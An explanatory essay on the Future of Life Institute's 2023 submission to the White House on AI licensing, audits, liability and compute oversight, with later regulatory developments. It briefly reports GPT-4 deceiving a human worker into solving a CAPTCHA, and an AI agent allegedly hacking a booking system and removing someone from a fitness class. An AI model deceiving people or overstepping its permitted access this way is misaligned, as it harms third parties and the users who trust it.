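# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 Filing to the White House on National AI Priorities

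## The White House's questions and the institute's answer

In mid-2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) its views on what a national AI strategy should contain. OSTP, which advises the US president on science and technology, had asked the public for comments that May. FLI argued for four measures: licensing, third-party audits, liability, and oversight of computing power.

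Licensing, audits and liability are familiar from other industries. Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity without a regulator's permission, which the regulator can later withdraw. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines the developer or its AI system. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and strict liability applies whether or not one was careless. Oversight of computing power is more specific to AI. Developers train a large AI system by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. This computing power is usually called "compute", and the amount used in training is usually measured by the total number of operations. A government that knows who holds a lot of compute has a fair idea of who can build the most powerful systems.

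No copy of the filing has turned up. The only evidence of its contents is an unattributed one-line summary, which lists the four measures but gives no exact date, signatory, length or wording. The details below therefore come from FLI's other 2023 papers.

### The request for information

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) put its questions in a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency asks the public for written answers to set questions but does not propose a rule. *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 23 May. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, published it on 26 May, and comments closed on 7 July.

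OSTP wanted the answers for a National AI Strategy. As background, it listed what the Biden administration had already done, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework and a ban on exports of high-end AI chips to China. Of these three, only the export ban was binding on private companies.

The White House asked 29 questions. Eight concerned rights, safety and national security, five equity and civil rights, three democracy, seven the economy and jobs, and five the government's own use of AI. In the last, it invited respondents to raise anything else. Respondents could choose which questions to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, for example, concentrated on the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities (IST, 2023).

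Question 3 was the natural place for FLI to start. In it, OSTP asked whether any form of voluntary or mandatory oversight would help reduce the risks of AI, and whether other sectors had models worth copying. Its examples were "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing", which differ a good deal in strength. Registration only lets a regulator know who is doing what. Incentives reward good conduct without restricting other conduct. Under certification, a certifier attests that a product or company meets a standard, and whether that matters depends on whether the law requires the certificate. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without permission. OSTP endorsed none of these options, but it had raised licensing as a possibility before FLI answered.

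None of the 29 questions mentions audits, liability or compute by name. Respondents who wanted to discuss them had to do so under broader questions, such as question 1 (which specific measures would protect people's rights and safety, and who should carry them out) or question 7 (how to address national security risks).

If FLI followed OSTP's rules, its filing was the institute's only response and ran to at most ten pages, not counting the cover page and references. It would also have named the person or organisation responsible and given the numbers of the questions it addressed. OSTP did not accept late comments, so the filing must have reached docket OSTP-TECH-2023-0007, the public file for the notice and its replies, by 7 July.

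The trade news site MeriTalk reported 491 comments on the White House's request. Google and IBM both opposed a single new AI regulator, and IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Other respondents' positions were much closer to FLI's. The Federation of American Scientists proposed compulsory risk assessments for models that receive federal funding, according to TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, submitted *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues. It called for specific regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Like FLI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed compute.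 It discussed tracking the data centres able to produce frontier models. CNAS (2023) also raised know-your-customer checks, which require sellers of compute to establish who the buyer is.

The government had no obligation to act on the comments. OSTP committed only to consider each one, along with earlier responses to several other recent requests. An agency that proposes a formal rule must address significant objections before the rule can take effect, but an RFI contains no proposal to object to. OSTP is also an advisory office, so even if its staff had fully agreed with the institute, they could not have issued licences or made developers liable. That would have taken Congress or an agency with regulatory powers.

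### The institute and the pause letter

FLI has existed since 2014. In a memo to a Senate committee, the Future of Life Institute (2023) described its work as policy research and advocacy, grant-making and educational outreach. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants and was still an external adviser in 2025, according to Van Beek (2025), who wrote FLI's answer to a later OSTP request. FLI also addressed nuclear war in 2023. Its newsletter of 5 July, *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), opened with a simulation of nuclear war between Russia and the United States and an article about it by FLI's president, Max Tegmark.

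*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, made the Future of Life Institute widely known. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to start at once, include all key actors and be verifiable. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols under which systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories wanted to halt the race to ever larger models, not AI development in general. They also cited OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that this point had come.

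A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute listed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, first among the prominent signatories. The total on FLI's website eventually reached 31,810.

The paragraph about government near the end of the letter matters more for the White House filing than the proposed pause does. In it, the signatories asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, ways to mark synthetic content and trace leaked models, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Each request was a few words long, and FLI published a fuller version three weeks later.

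### The April brief

This was the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which came out on 12 April and which FLI last revised on the 19th. It has seven recommendations for governments:

1. Require independent audits and certification of certain AI systems before anyone deploys them.
2. Regulate access to computing power.
3. Establish capable AI agencies at national level.
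4. Establish liability for the harm that AI causes.
5. Introduce measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models.
6. Expand public funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

Much of FLI's argument depends on the concept of a general-purpose AI system, which can do, or be adapted to do, many distinct tasks, including some it was not trained for. FLI reasoned that it is easy to foresee that a credit-scoring program might discriminate against an ethnic group, but the uses and abilities of a general-purpose system are not fully known before release, so someone other than the developer should assess it first. The European Union was already drafting a law requiring assessments of high-risk systems. The United States had the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, and FLI objected that a company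 could follow it and still "accept" a risk that would fall on everyone else.

FLI took its plan for the national agencies from the economist Anton Korinek. The agency he proposed would monitor AI progress and decide which systems were advanced enough to need oversight. It could demand assessments of their effects, act on the risks it found and publish the general lessons. FLI added a duty to record accidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error.

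The recommendation on leaks came from the case of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to selected users. Someone leaked it in early March, and by April Meta still did not know who. FLI wanted governments to make developers watermark their models by inserting a hidden mark into the model's parameters or training the model to react in a recognisable way to certain inputs. It called this effective protection against theft, which seems too strong, because a watermark can help a company prove where a copy came from and sue but does not stop anyone from running the copy.

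On research funding, FLI contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the number of researchers was probably a lower bound. If governments built national AI laboratories, FLI wanted at least a quarter of the laboratories' resources to go to safety. Its last recommendation was a set of consumer protections: research on how to tell synthetic media from real media, laws requiring operators to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and a duty to put the user's interests first, so that an assistant could not quietly steer people towards a particular airline or drug.

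FLI admitted that governments might not manage all this in six months, but said a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started. Its recommendations to governments applied whether or not the laboratories paused, so it could keep making them after no pause happened.

### From certification to licences

The April brief already included three of the four measures in the White House filing: audits, liability and control of compute. It did not include the fourth, licensing of AI systems. It mentioned licences only in a passage on exports, about the permits that the US Commerce Department had required since 2022 for sending certain chips and related components to certain destinations. For AI systems, the Future of Life Institute asked in April for certification by accredited third-party auditors. The pause letter does not mention licences.

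FLI's move from its April scheme to licensing seems to change who has the power to refuse a system more than how strict the rules are. Under the April scheme, an accredited auditor would examine the system and issue a certificate, and the law would forbid deployment without one. Under a licensing scheme, the regulator itself grants permission and can withdraw it. Both schemes keep unapproved systems off the market. FLI had also asked in April that nobody get large amounts of compute without first completing a risk assessment, which is close to requiring a licence to train.

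The earliest dated FLI text with a clear call for AI licences is *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, a statement by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2023). It is dated 25 July, eighteen days after OSTP stopped taking comments. Aguirre wanted developers to need a licence before deploying a powerful system, and to get one only by proving the system "safe, secure, and ethical". He also asked for registration of large computing resources, a rigorous audit process, clear limits on intolerable risks, and the legal and technical means for the federal government to order an immediate pause. If the filing did argue for licensing, FLI took up the idea at least eighteen days earlier, possibly because OSTP had asked about it in question 3. Settling that would require the filing's wording.

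Aguirre's five points leave out liability, but the Future of Life Institute asked for it again in its September memo to the Senate committee, which was considering AI in health care, schools and the workplace. The memo called for strict liability, along with an "independent auditing and licensure regime" for powerful general-purpose systems. A central regulator would run that regime, while existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would handle narrower systems in their own fields.

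The one-line summary of the filing does not mention the other four recommendations FLI made in April, on national agencies, leaks, research funding and AI-generated content. This is weak evidence that FLI had dropped them, since Aguirre still called safety funding crucial in July and the proposal for a central regulator had returned by September. Neither FLI's 5 July newsletter nor the next one, *Hollywood Talks AI* of 1 August, mentions the OSTP filing, although the August issue links to Aguirre's Senate statement. Perhaps the institute regarded the filing as routine.

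The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave licensing much more prominence in the autumn. On 25 October FLI and Encode Justice, another advocacy group, wrote to eight members of Congress, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to ask for three federal policies on AI. They titled the letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023).

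## Licensing and control of computing power

FLI wanted to use computing power to determine which developers need a license and to catch those who don't apply for one. A large training run would bring a developer under the rules, and companies that sell or rent chips could turn away anyone who had not followed the rules.

### How the April scheme would work

FLI detailed its proposal for computing power in the April brief. Before obtaining the chips to train a model like GPT-4, a company would need to complete a risk assessment with a detailed plan for limiting harm to individuals, communities and society. FLI thought training such a model required thousands of specialised chips running for months. The assessment would have to cover downstream risks, such as those that appear when other firms build products on the model, and ensure that the developer ran its own know-your-customer checks.

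The Future of Life Institute also proposed customer checks by all high-volume sellers of components for high-performance computing, and by cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The checks were meant to address two gaps in US export rules. The rules required permits only for certain destinations, so they gave the government little information about anyone assembling a large cluster inside the United States. Companies in the restricted countries had also got around the rules by renting chips from cloud providers.

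A developer might still get past the sellers, for instance by lying. Governments would therefore monitor the use of compute in data centres in their territory. They would also regulate chip supply chains so that a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, could alert them to a large unauthorised training run. FLI cited a design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for limiting how and when developers train AI systems. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records. This would provide much less than the alert FLI wanted. A large run uses thousands of chips at once, each handling only a small part of it, so an alert would have to combine reports from many of them, and FLI did not explain how.

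FLI also did not give a figure for how much compute counts as large. It asked only that the developer complete the assessment, and did not say that a regulator could reject a bad one. FLI had criticised the voluntary US framework for much the same weakness. The national agency it proposed elsewhere in the brief might have addressed this, since that agency could act on risks that assessments revealed.

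### The licence FLI asked for in October

By October 2023 FLI clearly wanted a regulator to make the decision. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) made the case for licences to a Senate forum on 24 October. He divided AI into narrow systems for one task or field, controllable general-purpose systems that perform up to about the level of the brightest people, and uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, that far exceed people at nearly every cognitive task.

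Developers would need a licence before deploying highly capable general-purpose systems, or narrow systems for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would first examine each system, and the developer would have to prove it fit to deploy. The government would not license even the development of uncontrollable AI, at least until it was "absolutely certain" that it had sufficient protocols to keep such systems in check. Tegmark was in practice asking for a ban, since nobody can be absolutely certain of that.

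A licence could also restrict who gets a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. In the CNAS filing to OSTP, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) pointed out that someone who has downloaded a model can train it further for dangerous purposes with very little extra compute. Compute controls would miss this because chip sellers would not notice it.

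Tegmark asked for less control over compute than FLI had in April. Developers would register when they bought or leased large amounts of hardware, and again when they carried out large training runs. A register helps a regulator enforce security standards and respond to incidents, but it does not stop a training run. His proposed ban on developing uncontrollable AI would need something stronger than registration, because the regulator would have to recognise such a system before anyone had trained it.

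The next day Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute backed a "tiered federal licensing regime" in their letter to Congress. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The two groups did not specify the number of tiers or the boundaries between them. Independent evaluators would check for bias, manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and the developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. The groups described the regime as similar to one in a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published in September, under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

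The letter's model for the oversight body was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. This is an odd choice for a licensing scheme, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards and the agency polices them afterwards through tests and recalls. Tegmark's examples, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), fit better, since both approve products in advance.

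Only Congress could have created such a regime in full. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the government's existing powers and concluded that they would not be enough. The nearest substitute was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. In theory, the president could use it to reserve scarce chips for companies that met licence conditions. But no president had used its power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War, and the institute thought such an aggressive use unlikely. Export controls apply to transfers to foreigners and generally do not cover openly published software.

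### Why compute

Compute is one of the few things a regulator can know about a model before it exists. Fist and colleagues wrote that nobody could reliably tell from a developer's plans whether a model would have dangerous capabilities, but the planned number of operations is known in advance.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also argued that compute is easier to measure and monitor than talent, data or algorithms, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised, so a government has few companies to watch. It said that the compute used for a general-purpose model largely correlates with the model's capabilities and the size of its risks. FLI reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3.

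Other respondents to OSTP made similar, often more specific, arguments. Fist and colleagues thought the simplest licensing rule to enforce would cover any training run above a set amount of compute. They wanted licences for deployment and ideally for development too, because a thief or an insider can leak a model before its release. To capture the next generation of models, they suggested a threshold of around 10^27 "bit operations", a unit from the export rules, which is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations if the chips use 16-bit numbers. Such a run cost around $100 million in June 2023, and only a handful of developers could pay for one. Customer checks would affect far fewer than 1% of cloud users.

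Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI supported controls on compute but were less sure about licensing. They wanted developers to report large training runs, beginning with a voluntary pilot for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sellers would identify customers who bought very large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify theirs, and companies would face more review the more compute they wanted. They called licensing "a promising regulatory instrument" but did not know whether the next generation of models would warrant it. They thought risk assessments, outside scrutiny and security standards might be enough. Reporting and customer checks are useful with or without a licensing law.

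### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Two of FLI's reasons have held up well. Ball (2025) thinks compute controls are unsuitable for governing AI domestically, but agrees in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments can track chips much more easily than software, and that the best chips are among the hardest goods to make. The correlation between compute and capability is the weak point. More compute generally produces a better model if the methods stay the same, but the methods keep improving.

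Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A law that required a licence at 10^26 operations would by then have a threshold 36 times too high to cover that capability. Ball put the improvement at about 400% a year, which gives a similar two-year figure of 4 × 10^24 if it means a fivefold gain.

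The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since repealed, which used it as a trigger for reporting. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold would have missed those models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the count includes the later stages of training, and worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous systems. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 would still catch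 the strongest systems.

FLI had partly foreseen this. In April 2023 it acknowledged that better chips and algorithms would cut the resources needed, but it expected the most powerful systems to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the richest developers can combine the new algorithms with more chips. A compute threshold is therefore a fair guide to who is ahead, but a poor one to who can build a system with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because the compute needed for that falls every year.

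One fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold roughly every fifteen months to keep covering the same capability. Fist and colleagues recognised that algorithmic progress would undermine a fixed threshold, yet suggested that the licensing threshold might slowly rise, in line with capabilities and safety measures, so as not to burden smaller companies. A single threshold cannot both apply only to the leading developers, which requires raising it, and keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, which requires lowering it.

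Another possibility is to test what models can do. In its June 2024 response to a Senate roadmap on AI, the Future of Life Institute asked for thresholds "inclusive of, but not limited to, training compute", any one of which would subject a system to scrutiny. This is a sensible change, but a capability test requires a trained model, which someone may already have stolen by the time it is tested. A developer can also train a model to do well on the tests.

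In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on an earlier measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever that stage adds. Ball had made a similar complaint about thresholds based on models. Some of these thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier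 but owed much of their ability to the second stage.

Ball proposed regulating companies. A rule for frontier developers would cover their security and research practices and all their models, including those they use only internally. It would apply to Anthropic whatever the size of its training runs. This seems the best of the proposed fixes for the large, well-known developers, who are few and easy to find. It would miss developers the regulator doesn't know about, so customer checks by chip sellers and cloud companies remain useful for those cases.

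### Startups, incumbents and existing law

In *Comments of Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship* (2023), two groups that speak for entrepreneurs told OSTP that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. They argued that big firms have compliance teams and plenty of revenue to pay for them, while the average seed-stage startup has about $55,000 a month to work with. The groups preferred voluntary audits, with legal protection for companies that took part, and wanted binding rules only for truly high-risk uses.

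In 2023, FLI's side could easily answer the objection about incumbents. The CNAS threshold would have applied to training runs costing $100 million. A startup setting aside $55,000 a month would need about 150 years to save that much, so the licence requirement would have fallen on OpenAI, Google and a few others. This answer gets weaker if the government lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same capability would cost under $3 million to train, even if chips got no cheaper, and plenty of startups can raise that much. A rule based on company size avoids this problem but exempts small, capable developers.

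The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre, objected to licensing AI. Stout (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, allowed that some applications, such as military weapons, might need a licence, but called licensing "broadly inadvisable" because AI technologies are so diverse. He argued that nobody would want a single set of rules for every use of a camera, and that general laws already deal with covert filming and the theft of trade secrets. Similarly, he thought the FDA should keep medical devices safe whether or not they contain AI, and other agencies should add rules for their own sectors when they find gaps. In his view, a central regulator would understand each industry less well, delay products and favour established companies such as OpenAI.

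Tegmark accepted much of this for narrow systems, where he thought existing regulation might need only minor changes. He proposed a central authority for general-purpose systems, which fall under many agencies. Fist and colleagues added that sector regulators would duplicate much of each other's work if each had to oversee the development of the same general-purpose model. The camera comparison also fails when one system can cause harm on a large scale. Ball, who does not favor central regulators, imagined an AI system that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with uses, the police would have to pursue every case, while the developer, who could have prevented them all, might have little or no duty to do so.

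Stout's view of the risks now looks mistaken. He called the AI of 2023 "essentially sophisticated prediction engines" and regarded the fear of superintelligence as largely theoretical. By December 2026 Kaplan was discussing how developers could keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, from happening without human oversight.

Stout and Tegmark also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Stout said that precautionary regulation often does net harm even in the nuclear industry, citing a study which found that Japan's retreat from nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident had raised mortality. Tegmark argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over thirty years. Both examples involve a costly overreaction to an accident, but the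 history of nuclear power cannot show whether AI is likely to have such an accident without early rules, which is where the two men disagree.

### The regulator and the chips

Ball accepted that frontier AI needs some governance but argued against giving the job to a single government agency. Regulated companies often shape their regulator's rules, partly because they know more than it does. He worried more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens. An agency with power over all frontier systems would give each of them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Congress might also underfund the agency, as it had the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip export controls with outdated computer systems. Ball preferred several competing private bodies, authorised by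 the government, which developers could choose to join.

A narrow law would partly address this. If Congress allowed the regulator to refuse a licence only on grounds of safety and security, lobbyists for the professions would have much less to ask for. The "ethical" and "fair" tests in FLI's October letter would leave more room for lobbying, since almost any interest group can present its case as one about fairness. Fees from applicants could help fund the regulator, as they do at the FDA, but would also make it more dependent on the companies it licenses.

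Ball's objection to controls inside the chips is harder to answer. A mechanism that inspects computations for misuse of AI would be, at the least, a government-mandated security hole in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a way to watch everything people do with those chips. He pointed to Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks at least partly through access points that the law required for police wiretaps. Controls inside chips could also push users towards an underground market and give other countries more reason to build their own chips.

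FLI's firmware alarm was aimed more narrowly at detecting large unauthorised training runs, but it would still have had to distinguish training runs from other work and report to the government. Customer checks and registration do not require such monitoring, because the seller needs to know only who is buying and how much. When FLI returned to the subject in October 2023, neither Tegmark's statement nor the licensing letter repeated the firmware proposal.

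## Independent audits and liability for harm

A register of large training runs would show a regulator who is building a powerful model, but not whether the model is safe to release. FLI wanted independent auditors to check this before release, and developers to be liable if their systems still caused harm. The April brief is again the best guide to both measures.

### What the auditors would certify

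The Future of Life Institute proposed compulsory audits for any model that is general-purpose, took a lot of compute to train, or is meant for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Read literally, this would include a small general-purpose model trained by a student, which FLI probably did not intend.

Accredited auditors would test each model on a range of benchmarks, including some for weaponisation and unethical behaviour. FLI cited OpenAI's own description of GPT-4's risks when discussing weaponisation, and for unethical behaviour it cited MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which a model plays text-based games while researchers count how often it seeks power, harms others or breaks ethical rules.

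To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures to reduce the risks, disclose any remaining risk, and have a set procedure for limiting the harm. The remaining risk had to be "tolerable", but FLI did not specify who would judge this. If the developer did, it could accept the risk, as under the voluntary US framework. Leaving the judgment to the auditor would let a private firm decide how much danger the public should bear.

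FLI took the structure from the conformity assessments in the EU's draft AI Act, which required high-risk systems to be assessed against agreed standards before deployment and again after any substantial modification. The draft required an independent assessor only in some cases, whereas FLI wanted one every time. The EU kept the draft's approach when it adopted the Act in 2024, and developers assess their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk.

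In a later memo on a Senate bill, the *AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, FLI asked for external assessment of "critical-impact" systems, including advanced general-purpose ones. It wanted the Secretary of Commerce to have the final decision, with the power to keep a system from the public if the reported information showed an unacceptable risk. FLI also asked that companies lose the right to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The memo is dated 16 May 2023, but the senators did not introduce the bill until that November, so FLI probably wrote the memo in May 2024.

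Another critic of the industry, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023), had a higher opinion of the voluntary framework than FLI did and told OSTP that the national strategy should incorporate parts of it. EPIC also wanted the government to give companies and agencies practical regulatory guidance, and to put risks and rights ahead of rapid adoption.

### Standards, independence and access

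In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet run such a scheme well. Financial auditors work from detailed rules, such as when a firm may count a sale as revenue, but nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for a "fair" or "safe" model. New York City's law requires only bias audits of AI hiring tools, yet the city twice delayed enforcement, from January to July 2023, because so many people asked what the audits had to contain.

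Standards can take decades to develop and adopt. US government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986, but American airports did not start collecting all ten prints until 2008. An AI standard that took even a fifth as long would be out of date by the time it took effect.

Tests for weaponisation also need a baseline, because an auditor has to measure how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. Guha and colleagues compared the advice on pandemic viruses that chatbots had given in an MIT study with what they could find on Wikipedia, and found them very similar. Their method is right, but we can infer little from their result about the far stronger models of 2026.

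The second problem is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. But it appears to have severely limited what the auditor examined, and it required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Its competitor Pymetrics framed the questions for its own "neutral" audit and later lobbied for the New York law. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds rather than by the polluting firms. Even independent auditors can be inconsistent. Health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation.

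Government auditors would avoid the conflict of interest, but there are too few of them. Guha and colleagues thought the Federal Trade Commission, the most likely candidate, lacked the technical staff to run a full auditing programme. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government.

They still favoured third-party audits, because the government could use them to check companies' claims without greatly expanding its own staff. Their remedies were to pool auditors' pay, restrict auditors from selling other services to the companies they examine, and create an oversight board like the one Congress set up for accountants after the Enron scandal. That board registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards and inspects completed audits. It expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, which is a poor result for a profession well over a century old, but one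 that would be unknown without the inspections.

Auditors can also work around the lack of standards. SOC 2, a common cybersecurity audit, checks whether a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them, so the auditor needs no agreed definition of a safe product. However, a company can make the audit easier by setting itself easier rules.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois has taken roughly this approach. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

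The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. Under that section, a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. The framework must cover subjects such as cybersecurity and the risks of using a model internally, but the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can therefore find that a company complied without finding that its models are safe. The audit requirement also doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model after a bad report. Under FLI's 2023 scheme, auditors would have assessed whether models were safe, and a company could not have released a model after a bad report.

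The Act deals with some of the problems that Guha and colleagues identified, but the company still picks and pays the auditor. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

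The Act's penalties are small. They run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A first penalty would cost the smallest company covered at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Embarrassment over a published report may be a stronger incentive to comply.

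California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. As Xinhua described them, neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

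OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The standards are still developing, but someone has to train and vet auditors before Illinois's requirement begins, and California's registry could help. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Accounting took decades to become a profession, and its self-regulation still failed to prevent the Enron scandal.

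Other audit requirements are further from what FLI had in mind. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on age-appropriate design. Both deal with online content and services, not with whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

### Strict and joint liability

Audits will miss some problems, and liability determines who pays for the resulting harm. The April brief recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions. Suppose a developer tests a general-purpose model as carefully as anyone in the industry, but the model still outputs ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse gives it to a patient. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient has to show that the developer was careless, for example by skipping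 a test that a reasonable company would have run. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the patient has to show only that the model caused the injury.

FLI also wanted joint and several liability for developers and the businesses that deploy their models, if the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment. Suppose a bank builds a payments assistant on a licensed model, and the assistant sends a customer's $200,000 to a fraudster. If both companies are liable, the customer can collect the full $200,000 from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the bank has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the customer.

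FLI argued that it is hard to assign blame for a system that its own developers do not fully understand. It cited a case in which GPT-4 deceived a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. Yet FLI also wrote that the law should impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which negligence law already does.

The choice between the two rules has become more urgent now that AI agents act on people's behalf. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under strict liability, the developer could owe the person who was removed compensation regardless of its safeguards. Under the other rule, a court would first have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

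### Companies that cannot pay

The economic case for strict liability is that a company that pays for all the harm it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce the developer's expected damages from $10 million to $5 million, saving more than it costs, so the developer buys it.

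Now suppose the developer has only $200 million to lose, too little to pay for the full harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its expected damages fall from $4 million to $2 million, so it skips the $3 million precaution. In this example, any developer worth less than $300 million would do the same.

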